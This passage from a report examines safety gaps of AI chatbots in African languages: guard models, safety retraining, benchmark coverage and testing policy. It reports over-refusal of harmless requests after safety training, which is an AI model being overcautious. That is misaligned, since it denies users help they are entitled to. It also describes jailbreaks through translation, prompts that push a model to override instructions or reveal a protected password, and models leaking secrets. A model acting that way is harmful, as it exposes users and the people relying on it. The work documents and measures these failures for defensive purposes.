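Developers can try to narrow the safety gap by putting a guard model around the chatbot or by training the chatbot further. Researchers tried both for African languages in 2025 and 2026. Many existing guard models did badly, but modest amounts of extra training improved both guard models and chatbots. It is less clear how often these methods cause requests to be wrongly refused, but the rate was high in Hausa, where researchers measured it directly.

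### Why both layers matter

A product can be less safe in isiZulu than in English even if its chatbot refuses equally well in both, because its guard model may catch fewer harmful answers in isiZulu. Suppose the chatbot gives harmful answers to 10 of every 100 harmful requests in each language. If the guard model blocks eight of the ten in English but only two in isiZulu, two harmful answers reach users in English and eight in isiZulu. The guard model can also block harmless requests. If it wrongly flags 30 of every 100 in isiZulu, those 30 requests go unanswered, however good the chatbot is.

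A good safety filter can block a weak chatbot's harmful answers, but it can't make garbled replies useful.

### Guard models and local rules

Many guard models look for a fixed list of harms. *UbuntuGuard* (Findings of ACL 2026) instead gives a guard model a written policy and tests whether it can tell when a chatbot has violated that policy. In principle, a country or a hospital could then supply its own policy without retraining the guard model.

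The test started from questions that 155 experts, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders, had written for a Google-led project in six African countries. One question was about the belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for each question. Two other language models then wrote a pair of conversations, one that followed the rules and one that broke at least one of them. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into African languages, and an automatic quality check removed poor translations, leaving 2,307 test conversations in ten languages.

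*UbuntuGuard* scores models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe texts that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Guards with the same middling F1 can behave very differently. On a set of 100 safe and 100 unsafe texts, a guard that flags 60 of the unsafe texts and 20 of the safe ones has a precision of 75%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of 67%. A guard that flags all 200 has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and also an F1 of 67%.

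The table shows eight of the 15 models. In the middle column of scores, the rules stayed in English and only the conversation was in an African language.

| Model | Type | All English | English rules | All African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard, fixed harms | 50.2% | 44.5% | 37.6% |
| PolyGuard 7B | Multilingual guard, fixed harms | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
| CultureGuard 8B | Multilingual guard, fixed harms | 86.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
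| DynaGuard 8B | Guard, reads rules | 82.1% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Guard, reads rules | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Guard, reads rules | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General model | 98.5% | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | General model | 98.4% | 83.1% | 80.6% |
| Average of all 15 | | 83.5% | 66.7% | 61.7% |

Fourteen of the 15 models did worse when the rules and conversations were both in an African language than when both were in English. Several models looked almost perfect in English, so this drop supports the paper's conclusion that English-centred tests overstate multilingual safety. If about half of the conversations break a rule, as the paired design suggests, a model that flagged every conversation would score about 67%. Six of the 15 models scored lower than that in African languages. Eleven did better when the rules stayed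 in English, so an African organisation might get better results by writing its policy in English, even for conversations in Hausa.

Translation errors probably account for some of the drop. The translated rules averaged only 43% on the automatic check in Igbo, compared with 93% in Kiswahili, and mistakes could still pass the filter. People checked just 20 translations in each of four languages. When everything was translated, error rates were highest in Chichewa (44%) and Luganda (42%), which also had the fewest test conversations (39 and 74).

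Guards with fixed lists of harms were also at a disadvantage because the test marked them against rules they weren't built to follow. That helps explain their low scores in English, but not their further drop in African languages. When everything was in an African language, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, a specialised guard that reads rules, came second only to DeepSeek. This contradicts the paper's claim that large general models consistently beat such guards.

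### Safe and unsafe versions of the same situation

*AfriGuard* (October 2026) has a much larger collection of prompts, in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kiswahili, Oromo, Shona, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. xAI's Grok 3 wrote about 500 scenarios for each language, set in countries where people speak it. The researchers chose Grok partly because other models refused to write about sensitive topics. For each scenario, Grok wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts in English, along with suitable answers. In one Kiswahili example about charity fraud in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the safe prompt asks how to register a charity legally.

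Google Translate produced the African-language versions, which native speakers then corrected. Three native speakers per language labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe. They also rated at least 98% of the scenarios as plausible and authentic in every language except Wolof, where the figure was about 85%.

The pairs are useful because a filter can't classify them correctly from the topic alone. But Grok was told to write prompts that were either harmless or "highly dangerous or illegal", so there are few borderline cases. The native speakers agreed almost perfectly on the labels, partly because those with lower agreement had to review their work. Real users' questions are often harder to classify, so a poor score here is worrying, but a good score is only weak evidence that a filter will work in practice.

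Nearly half of the guard models tested in *AfriGuard* scored 53.1% or less in the African languages, which is close to random guessing. The score is the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe labels, weighted by the number of prompts with each label. On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, random guessing scores about 50% and flagging everything scores 33%.

Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other guards more often flagged safe ones. A company that switched from Llama Guard or WildGuard to one of the others might therefore give fewer dangerous answers but wrongly block more customers. General chatbots from the large companies made far fewer mistakes of either kind. The best open model, AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, which has extra training in African languages, scored 90.6%.

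The models were much worse at naming the type of harm than at spotting it. Even the best scored under 60% when choosing among ten categories. They did worst on "systemic risks", such as sabotage of infrastructure, and "ethical and moral risk", such as manipulation that may be legal.

### Recognising harm and answering well

*AfriGuard* also tested how chatbots answered the prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers from 0 to 100 for safety, cultural understanding and language quality. The table shows the safety and language scores for six of the ten models.

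| Model | Safety, African | Safety, English | Language quality, African | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

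The safety gap was 2.1 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 43.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. AfriqueQwen was very good at labelling prompts as unsafe but scored only 55.1 for the safety of its own answers. A model can evidently classify a harmful request correctly and still give an unsafe answer.

The scores cover harmless as well as harmful prompts, and the judge marked down unjustified refusals, so the scores are not refusal rates. The judge also marked down what the paper calls "incidental non-assistance", where a response avoids giving harmful help only because it is incoherent, irrelevant, incomplete or in the wrong language. This is close to *TukaBench*'s deflection label, but here it counts as unsafe. Llama's score of 32.2 therefore doesn't mean that it gave harmful help two thirds of the time. Its score of 8.4 for language quality suggests that many of its answers were barely usable.

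The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, belongs to the same family as the top scorer, GPT-5.6 Luna, and may favour answers that resemble its own. The researchers chose it because, in a trial, it graded almost all of the items with unsafe prompts in African languages, while Claude Fable 5 refused or failed to grade 71% of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash 36%. Gemini's failure rate in English was only 5%, so its safeguards seem to have reacted more strongly to the African-language versions. Similar behaviour could also hinder moderators or journalists.

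Native speakers of Amharic, Kiswahili and Yoruba agreed with 87% to 96% of the judge's labels. This is much higher than the 65% agreement between GPT-4.1 and native speakers in *TukaBench*. But the reviewers were asked whether they agreed with the labels, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling the answers independently. The published agreement rates also combine all the models, so they can't show whether the judge scored Luna too favourably.

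### Small filters

Most guard models are too large to run easily on a phone or an old server. *AfriGuard* therefore trained a filter with only 270 million parameters, starting from a model that already covered African languages. Its training data combined the ten-language collection with English prompts set in 40 African countries. The filter was competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, which is more than 30 times larger but scored only 53.1% in the African languages. The filter's training and test prompts came from the same generator, so it might do less well on messages from real users.

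The same project built a detector that identifies whether an answer is a refusal. It scored over 90% in both English and the African languages, while an existing detector scored under 70%. However, the new detector takes both the prompt and the answer as input, and in its training data every unsafe prompt comes with a refusal and every safe prompt with a helpful answer. It could therefore score well by recognising unsafe prompts without learning what a refusal looks like.

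In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to build a safety filter for 100 languages without collecting data in each. They grouped the languages by how similarly an existing multilingual model represented them, then trained the filter on machine-translated examples in 13 languages drawn from the groups, including Kiswahili. They tested it in Hausa and Afrikaans, which were not in its safety training. The larger version, with about 560 million parameters, had an average F1 of 86.3% in English, 84.0% in Afrikaans and 83.9% in Hausa. The smaller version, the only one they released, averaged 83.7% in English, 82.7% in Afrikaans and 79.1% in Hausa.

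Those averages are a poor measure of how often the filters wrongly block requests. Some of the six tests, such as StrongREJECT, contain only harmful requests, so flagging too much doesn't lower a filter's score. JailbreakBench has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and on its Hausa version the small filter scored 66.4%, about what it would score by flagging everything. The larger one scored 71.5%. On XSTest, a multilingual test for exaggerated caution, the two filters averaged 67.0% and 69.8%. The filters probably block many harmless requests, and machine-translated tests may miss further problems. Bansal and Mishra found weaker performance on a natively collected test of cultural harms, where the larger filter scored 56.8%.

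### Retraining the chatbot

*AfriGuard* also gave small chatbots further training on about 46,000 examples. The simplest method, training on prompts paired with suitable answers, raised Tiny Aya Earth's F1 for telling safe from unsafe prompts in African languages from 75.5% to 86.8%. The safety score for the model's answers rose from 50.3 to 68.7 in African languages and from 78.4 to 84.4 in English, so the gap narrowed from 28 points to 16. Language quality also improved, but cultural understanding didn't.

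Another version of the training made the model state whether the prompt was safe, and name the type of harm, before answering. This worked almost as well as the simple method for Tiny Aya Earth, but it cut AfriqueQwen3.5 4B's safety score in African languages from 50.5 to 38.5, while the simple method raised it to 73.9. The judge penalised unjustified refusals, so these gains can't come from refusing everything, but a combined score could still rise even if the model refused more harmless requests.

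Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, measured that drawback in Hausa. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 examples translated from an English safety collection, 3,000 of which people had corrected. The model first learned to imitate the good answers. Some versions then had preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Gemini graded the models' responses to 500 harmful and 200 harmless Hausa prompts.

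| Version | Answers judged safe | Harmless requests wrongly refused | Helpfulness | Language quality on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 9.6% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| Imitation, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| Imitation, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| Preference training added, 3,000 | 100% | 11.0% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Preference training added, 10,000 | 100% | 11.0% | 23.5% | 3.6% |

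Although the study calls the first column a refusal rate, the original model got its perfect score mostly by writing poor Hausa. After imitation training, its refusals were more readable, but it also refused many more harmless requests. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected translations reduced these wrongful refusals, but they were still about two and a half times as common as in the original model.

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that preference training taught the model to judge more precisely when to refuse. However, the model's rate of wrongful refusals may have fallen because it had stopped refusing. In their published examples, its answers to two harmful requests after preference training were incoherent or close to those of the original model, and contained no real refusal.

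Even the helpfulness scores are too high. When asked what *dahu* is (a Hausa food made from millet), one version of the model described an organisation that looks after animals, and Gemini rated the answer helpful and high-quality. The study shows that safety training can't do much for a model that can barely write the language, but it used only one fairly old, small model, so it doesn't show whether a stronger one would face the same trade-off.

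### Using the model's English as a teacher

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained models without writing answers for them to learn from. Like the work on shared safety neurons, their method relies on safety behaviour that the model already has in English. It uses two copies of the model. The "teacher" receives a harmful request in both English and another language, with instructions to reason in English and answer in the other language. The "student" receives the request only in the other language. Training then moves the student's predictions for each word towards the teacher's.

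Some words matter more than others, so each one gets a weight:

weight = teacher's confidence × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred word)

If the teacher's confidence in a word that begins a refusal is 0.9 and the student gives that word a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. For a filler word with values of 0.6 and 0.9, the weight is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.06. Training therefore concentrates on words where the teacher's confidence is high and the student's probability is low.

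The training languages were English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Kiswahili, the only African language in the safety tests, was not among them. These are the shares of MultiJail requests in Kiswahili that got an unsafe or invalid answer, using the version of the method in which the student writes the practice answers:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5% | 4.1% |
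| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.9% | 67.6% |

The Llama results are impressive for a language the training didn't include. For comparison, Qin and colleagues also tried steering Llama 3 with Wang and colleagues' refusal direction, but this only reduced its rate to 67.3%. Qwen3's high rate after training is mostly due to its poor Kiswahili. With a second version of the method, in which the teacher writes the practice answers, its rate was 63.8% (57.1% invalid answers and 6.7% unsafe answers).

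Llama 3 kept its general abilities, with its score on a multilingual knowledge test almost unchanged at 48.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers cut that score to 17.7%. Exam questions and maths problems don't measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, so some of the safety gains could come from excessive caution.

### Who could afford the repairs

Closing the gap in the larger African languages looks cheap for the companies that build the leading models. Qin and colleagues put the cost of generating training answers at $450 to $1,200 for the methods that need them, and at zero for their own method. These figures exclude computing and the translation of prompts, and they apply to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A frontier developer would pay more, but still very little compared with the cost of building the model. GPT-5.6 Luna's small gap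 suggests that good results are already possible. Teaching a model to write the language well is the expensive part, but companies also have commercial reasons to do that.

African universities and businesses could afford some of this too. *AfriGuard* fine-tuned each chatbot on a single high-end graphics processor, and a small filter needs less computing power. Staffing was a larger part of the effort, with 30 annotators, ten language coordinators and five other staff. The Lacuna Fund and Google.org supported the project. Adding another language in the same way would take a coordinator and three trained native speakers, which a modest grant could cover.

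Filters and further training cost much more for languages that machine translation can't handle. *AfriGuard*, Lemofouet and colleagues, and Bansal and Mishra all relied on machine translation for their training data. *UbuntuGuard* dropped Tumbuka, a language spoken in Malawi, because the Tumbuka translations scored close to zero. Speakers of such languages would have to write the training data from scratch, and a chatbot that doesn't know the language would still answer badly.

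A business that builds on someone else's chatbot can add its own filter, but the filter may block harmless requests in languages it handles poorly. Someone who wants harmful help from an open model can leave the filter out. People who use a company's own app can neither add a filter nor retrain the model, so they depend on the developer to fix the problem, even if the fix would cost little.

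## Which African languages are tested, and what adequate testing requires

Developers can fix a safety gap only after someone has found it. Published safety tests cover a small fraction of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, most often Kiswahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic. Kenya has joined other governments in testing models in Kiswahili, and the leading companies have promised to test more languages, but they can choose which ones. Testing for everyday harms in one more language is affordable, but testing whether models will help with weapons or cyberattacks is much harder because few people have the necessary combination of language skills, expertise and security clearance.

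### Capability scores are not safety results

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. A card may give scores in an African language without showing how the model handles harmful requests in that language, because many multilingual tests measure only ability.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes tests of the company's models in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Kiswahili and Yoruba. OpenAI and outside researchers translated two existing tests, ARC-Easy (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), and wrote small reading tests in Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. On one of the translated tests, GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% in English, 58.5% in Hausa and 42.7% in Amharic.

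None of these tests measures refusals. TruthfulQA comes closest to testing safety, since a model that repeats a medical myth can hurt someone, but it contains no requests that a model ought to decline. Anyanwu and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini almost never refused harmful requests in Yoruba, which no reading test would have revealed.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, measures how models respond to hazardous requests. It covers English, French and Chinese, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese planned, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). French is an official language in many African countries, but none of the current or planned languages is native to Africa. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes the consortium's work on further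 languages as research.

### Which languages are ready for a benchmark

MLCommons has also paid for a study of which African languages a safety benchmark could include, *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026). Researchers from Masakhane, an African language-technology community, sorted 58 languages into three groups and put all the others in a fourth. They looked at how much web text exists in each language, how well Gemini translated into it, how many people speak it, and whether any country where it is spoken has a national AI policy.

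The table compares their groups with the languages in *TukaBench* and *AfriGuard*, two of the broadest tests built with native speakers.

| Readiness group | Languages | In *TukaBench* or *AfriGuard* | Examples in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | 8: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, isiZulu, Kiswahili, Shona, Yoruba | Somali, Kinyarwanda, Northern Sotho |
| Mostly ready | 10 | 3: isiXhosa, Oromo, Twi | Setswana, Tsonga, Tumbuka |
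| Emerging | 33 | 1: Wolof | Lingala, Luganda, Tigrinya |
| Foundational support needed | All others | None | Igala |

*The 33 "emerging" languages include Kanuri and Tamasheq twice each, once for each script.*

So the two tests cover only about half of the languages that the report considers fully ready. Somali and Kinyarwanda would be obvious additions.

"Ready" here describes how easily someone could build a test, not how safely models behave. A model may not even be able to hold a conversation in a "ready" language. Azime and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o replied in the language of the prompt. In Sotho it often failed or switched to English, although both Northern and Southern Sotho are in the top group. Tumbuka counts as mostly ready, yet *UbuntuGuard* dropped it because the machine translations were so poor. The policy criterion is also a weak guide to testing. Only 12 of Africa's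 54 countries had a national AI policy when the researchers looked, but 41 of the 57 languages for which they had translation data are spoken in at least one of those 12.

The ranking is a sensible way to choose where to start, but it could steer money away from the languages with the worst safety problems. If harmful answers are most common in languages that a model only partly understands, as mismatched generalisation predicts, models may be more dangerous in the middle groups than in the top one. Testers can also start before a language is "ready". Faruna has already tested Gemini in Igala, which is in the bottom group.

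Academic coverage is thin too. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), reviewed 50 studies selected from about 1,500 search results. (Several of the researchers also worked on the Hausa retraining experiment.) The review named just three safety benchmarks for African languages: Faruna's *LSR*, *UbuntuGuard* and Uhura. *UbuntuGuard* tests guard models, while Uhura grew out of the science and truthfulness tests in the GPT-4o card. Of the three, only *LSR* measures how often a chatbot refuses, and it has 14 requests per language.

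The true number was already higher when the review appeared in August 2026, because *TukaBench* had come out in June. Lemofouet and colleagues acknowledge that they included only studies written in English from the main academic databases and may have missed local or recent work. Their search terms also named Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic, so they were more likely to find papers on these languages than on, say, Luganda. This may explain some of the apparent concentration on a few languages.

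Translating an English benchmark into another language would still leave gaps in testing. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Isa Inuwa-Dutse in which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, generated responses to Hausa speakers that described toxic local products as safe for people. An English benchmark is unlikely to include questions about those products.

### Kenya's test in Kiswahili

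Governments have tested at least one African language themselves. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK report on a joint exercise they carried out in the run-up to February 2025. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the exercise, in which participants translated more than 6,000 English prompts into nine languages. Kenya's team reviewed the answers in Kiswahili.

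The full English set had 699 prompts: 251 on jailbreaking, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some of the prompts were harmless. The jailbreaking prompts were mostly attempts to make a model override its earlier instructions, for example by revealing a password it had been told to protect. They therefore test something different from a translation jailbreak.

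The exercise tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, but the published results don't show which model is which. A response counted as acceptable if it was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. In every language, each model scored within about 10 to 15 percentage points of its English result.

Results in Kiswahili were much worse for jailbreaking, where only about 50% of the responses from at least one model were acceptable. With 251 prompts, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the result points to a real weakness. A shortage of training text can't be the whole explanation, because results in Japanese and Korean were about as bad. In tests run by Japan's team, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Some Kiswahili responses may also have been unacceptable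 because the model misunderstood the prompt, since responses had to be relevant as well as safe.

Results depended heavily on the model. In one category, the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by 31 percentage points, far more than the usual gap between English and another language. Kenya's reviewers also found problems that a single rate would not show. Some answers repeated the prompt, addressed a different question or switched to English. Others gave part of the harmful instructions before explaining that the activity was illegal, and in some cases a model disclosed a secret while promising to keep it.

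### How well the judge agreed with people

An LLM judge graded all the answers, and people then checked the grades. They disagreed with the judge in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. Those were the only languages above 5%, so the rate in Kiswahili was 5% or lower.

That looks much better than the result in *TukaBench*, where GPT-4.1 and native speakers chose different labels for about 20% of Kiswahili answers. The two studies used different judges, models and labels, which could explain some of the difference. Reviewers in the joint exercise could also see the judge's verdict before giving their own, as Japan's team points out, which probably made them more likely to agree with it. Most languages had only a few reviewers, with limited cross-checking.

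Even a genuinely low rate of disagreement can hide a serious problem. Japan's team published a full breakdown for 400 of the prompts, which gave 800 answers from the two models. People found 111 of these answers unacceptable. The judge caught 52 and missed 59:

share of all answers on whose acceptability they disagreed = 59 / 800 = 7.4%

share of unacceptable answers that the judge missed = 59 / 111 = 53%

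The first figure excludes another 159 answers that people and the judge both rated acceptable while disagreeing about whether the model had refused. Most answers were clearly fine, so the judge could agree with people about acceptability more than 92% of the time while missing over half of the bad answers. There is no equivalent breakdown for Kiswahili, so a rate of 5% or lower is not enough to show that the judge can be trusted in that language. The most common error across the exercise was accepting an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. The Kenyan reviewers also saw such answers.

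The models were not the most capable available even in early 2025, so the exercise is more useful as a test of the method than as evidence about current products. Vij and colleagues describe the results as indicative. They recommend adapting prompts to each culture, running every test several times, and hiding the judge's verdict and the model's name from reviewers.

### The New Delhi commitments

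In February 2026, AI companies publicly promised to test in more languages under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India announced at its AI summit. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the participants, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

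The commitments' wording leaves the companies a lot of freedom. According to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), they will evaluate multilingual capabilities on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts" and keep flexibility over tools, benchmarks and which AI systems to test. They will also work with local organisations on evaluations for under-represented languages. A company could keep the first promise by testing Hindi and Tamil but no African language. It could also test only how well a model understands a language, since the commitment covers "multilingual capabilities" and doesn't mention refusals.

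The commitments are voluntary, and ThePrint reports no deadline for the language tests. The same document sets a deadline of the next AI summit for a separate promise to publish statistics on how people use AI. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and other researchers from civil society groups and universities (2026) call the commitment a "massive step forward" but worry that it could become a box-ticking exercise. They want independent organisations to run tests. They also want companies to publish detailed results regularly and tell the communities that helped them what has improved.

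Companies are likely to begin with the languages of their largest markets. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* presents a test of knowledge and reasoning in Indian languages. The company calls India "an obvious starting point" and hopes to create similar tests for other regions. That order is reasonable for a business, but a language with far fewer speakers than Hindi, such as isiXhosa, could wait a long time for a test.

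### What the industry's own guidance recommends

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a brief with more specific advice in July 2026. The brief cites the New Delhi commitments as a sign that the gap is recognised, and gives guidance on how to test but no test results. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks, although much of its advice would apply to other harms.

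The Frontier Model Forum states that safety training "rarely occurs in non-English languages" and, when it does, covers only a few high-resource ones. It gives no figures or source, but the admission is notable because the Forum represents the companies that do the training. The claim is also consistent with mismatched generalisation as an explanation for the safety gap.

Because nobody can test every language in depth, the Forum suggests three tiers of coverage. A small group of priority languages would get full coverage, a second group would get basic coverage, and low-resource languages would get a "minimum safety floor" and some targeted research. The Forum doesn't assign languages to tiers or define the floor. Kiswahili and Hausa have enough speakers to qualify for one of the upper tiers, but the criteria for the top tier also include how many resources are available, which counts against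 almost every African language.

The tiers make sense for measuring how useful a model is to ordinary speakers, but they are a poor guide for jailbreak tests, because an attacker can pick whichever language works best, however few people speak it. The Forum recognises this and recommends broader coverage for those tests. A developer should therefore check refusals in isiZulu or Igala even if it has no plans to sell a product to speakers of those languages.

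The Forum also recommends that native speakers carry out the attacks, which would uncover failures that depend on local idioms or institutions. However, someone who uses isiZulu only to get around a model's safeguards may not speak it, and would then rely on machine translation in both directions. A good jailbreak test therefore needs both machine-translated requests and requests from native speakers.

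Tests also need different baselines for these two kinds of user. The Forum wants tests to measure uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what someone could do without it. The baseline for a person who reads only Hausa is what they could find in Hausa, which may be very little, while the baseline for an English speaker using a translation tool is everything available in English. The same answer could therefore help the Hausa reader a lot and the English speaker hardly at all.

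Several of the other recommendations address problems that have already distorted results in African languages:

| Recommendation | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Validate the LLM judge separately in each language | GPT-4.1 agreed with native speakers far more often in Kiswahili than in Amharic |
| Report results by language, not as one overall score | Claude Haiku 4.5 was much less safe in Yoruba than in Amharic |
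| Test the model and the finished product separately | A guard model may work well in English but not in isiZulu |
| Report how often graders disagree | Native speakers found Amharic answers the hardest to label in *TukaBench* |

The brief doesn't name any company that follows all of this advice, and nothing obliges the Forum's members to follow it. They would also have to pay for most of the work, which gives them a reason to prefer flexible tiers to fixed requirements, even if the tiers are also the most practical approach.

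### What one more language would take

Testing one company's model in isiZulu with 699 prompts, as many as the joint exercise used, would begin with translating the prompts and adapting them to South Africa. *TukaBench* used two native speakers per language for this, and *AfriGuard* used three, plus a coordinator.

The tester then sends each prompt to the model alone and to the full product, and two native speakers read every answer. The workload estimates below assume that each reading takes three minutes, though long answers would take more.

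| | One run | Three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,398 | 4,194 |
| Readings by two people | 2,796 | 8,388 |
| Total hours | 140 | 419 |

One run would take two people just under two weeks, and three runs would take them more than five weeks. A third speaker would have to settle their disagreements. The cost would be small for a frontier developer and manageable for a university with a grant.

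An LLM judge could do most of the reading, but people would first have to measure how many harmful answers it misses in isiZulu. To estimate the share it misses to within ten percentage points, they would need roughly

0.25 × (1.96 / 0.10)² ≈ 96

answers that people have labelled as harmful. If 14% of the answers are harmful, as in the Japanese breakdown, people would have to read about 690 answers to find 96. If only 5% are harmful, they would have to read 1,920. The safer the model, the more reading it takes to check the judge. Testers could save time by adding answers from weaker models, although a judge that works well on those might still miss subtler problems in answers from a stronger one.

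Testing speed matters because models change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, already lists the model as deprecated on its *GPT-6 Astra* page and recommends GPT-6.2 Astra instead. A five-week test can be out of date by the time it ends. The tester can reuse the translated prompts but has to collect and grade new answers.

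Tests for CBRN and cyber risks require subject expertise as well as native speakers. A native speaker can tell whether an answer in isiZulu is fluent, but not whether its chemistry is right. The Frontier Model Forum says that grading must combine native fluency with subject expertise and describes a shortage of people who have both, but it gives no staffing numbers. If each of the five fields (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber) needed two graders with both skills, one language would need ten such people, who may be impossible to find for a language like isiXhosa.

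A more realistic arrangement would pair two native speakers with experts who already grade the English tests. The speakers would translate each answer and explain anything ambiguous, and the experts would judge whether it gave real help. Translation might lose some technical detail, but recruiting two people is much easier than recruiting ten.

Both speakers would still need security clearance, because they would see the dangerous material. They couldn't use an ordinary translation service, which the Forum warns could leak it. Export controls may also restrict who can read the prompts and in which country, so a qualified isiXhosa speaker in South Africa might not be allowed to work on a test developed in the United States. The Forum suggests that national AI safety institutes could bring together native-speaking experts and provide secure facilities. Kenya was the only African country in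 the joint exercise, so most African languages don't yet have an obvious institute to organise this work.

Testers could reduce the need for staff with security clearance by working in two stages. They would first check, in as many languages as possible, whether the model clearly refuses requests that it refuses in English. If these requests contain no sensitive detail, native speakers without a scientific background could grade most of the answers. Experts would then examine only the languages in which the model failed to refuse. A model that deflects in isiXhosa would also go to the second stage, because its garbled answers might still contain useful information and a later model might understand the question.

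## Whether the gap gives African states a stake in frontier safety standards

Frontier safety standards set requirements for the most capable AI models before and after release. Some are laws, but many are companies' own policies or voluntary agreements with governments. Every country has an interest in them, since a model that helped someone make a weapon would be dangerous everywhere. The language gap gives African states a further interest, mainly in how companies and governments check that models comply. A rule against harmful help already formally applies to isiZulu, but testing a model in English shows little about how it behaves in isiZulu.

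### The case for a direct stake

Part of the case is about fairness, since someone who writes to a chatbot in Yoruba may get less protection than someone who writes to it in English. Cohere's *The AI Language Gap* (2024), a policy paper from a company that sells multilingual models, points out that such users may not know they are more exposed. They may also pay more, because models split text in some languages into more pieces and companies often charge by the piece. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) argues that when safety filters designed in English fail elsewhere, the harm falls mostly on people who are already marginalised.

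The gap also affects security. Anyone with a translation tool can try a request in isiZulu or Hausa, so a weakness in either language is a problem even for people who don't speak it. Cohere calls such weaknesses "backdoors". They give richer countries a selfish reason to care about how safely models behave in African languages.

That reason holds even for a model that is safer in African languages than in English. In *TukaBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 10.9% of requests in English and 7.5% in African languages. Suppose someone tries each request in English and then in one African language where the rate is 7.5%. If every request that works in the African language also works in English, the share of requests that work at least once stays at 10.9%. If no request works in both, the share is 10.9% + 7.5% = 18.4%. The actual share is probably between the two. A second attempt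 in English would also raise the share, so not all of the increase would be due to language.

However, other countries' interests only partly match those of African users. A garbled answer to a harmful request in isiZulu protects someone in Paris as well as a clear refusal does, but a model that garbles isiZulu is useless to a person in Durban with an innocent question. A company could also remove the vulnerability by blocking isiZulu. Kanepajs and colleagues warn that some defences against multilingual jailbreaks, such as telling a model to "think in English", make it less useful in other languages. African governments therefore have a good reason to help set safety standards, because others might accept a fix that leaves African users worse off.

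Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that African researchers and governments have had little influence on the global safety agenda, and that rules written without them may miss the risks that matter most on the continent. Language is a small part of their case, which also covers election interference, job losses, surveillance and dependence on foreign companies. They propose an African AI safety institute, an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, and tests in at least 25 African languages.

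### What African governments have said

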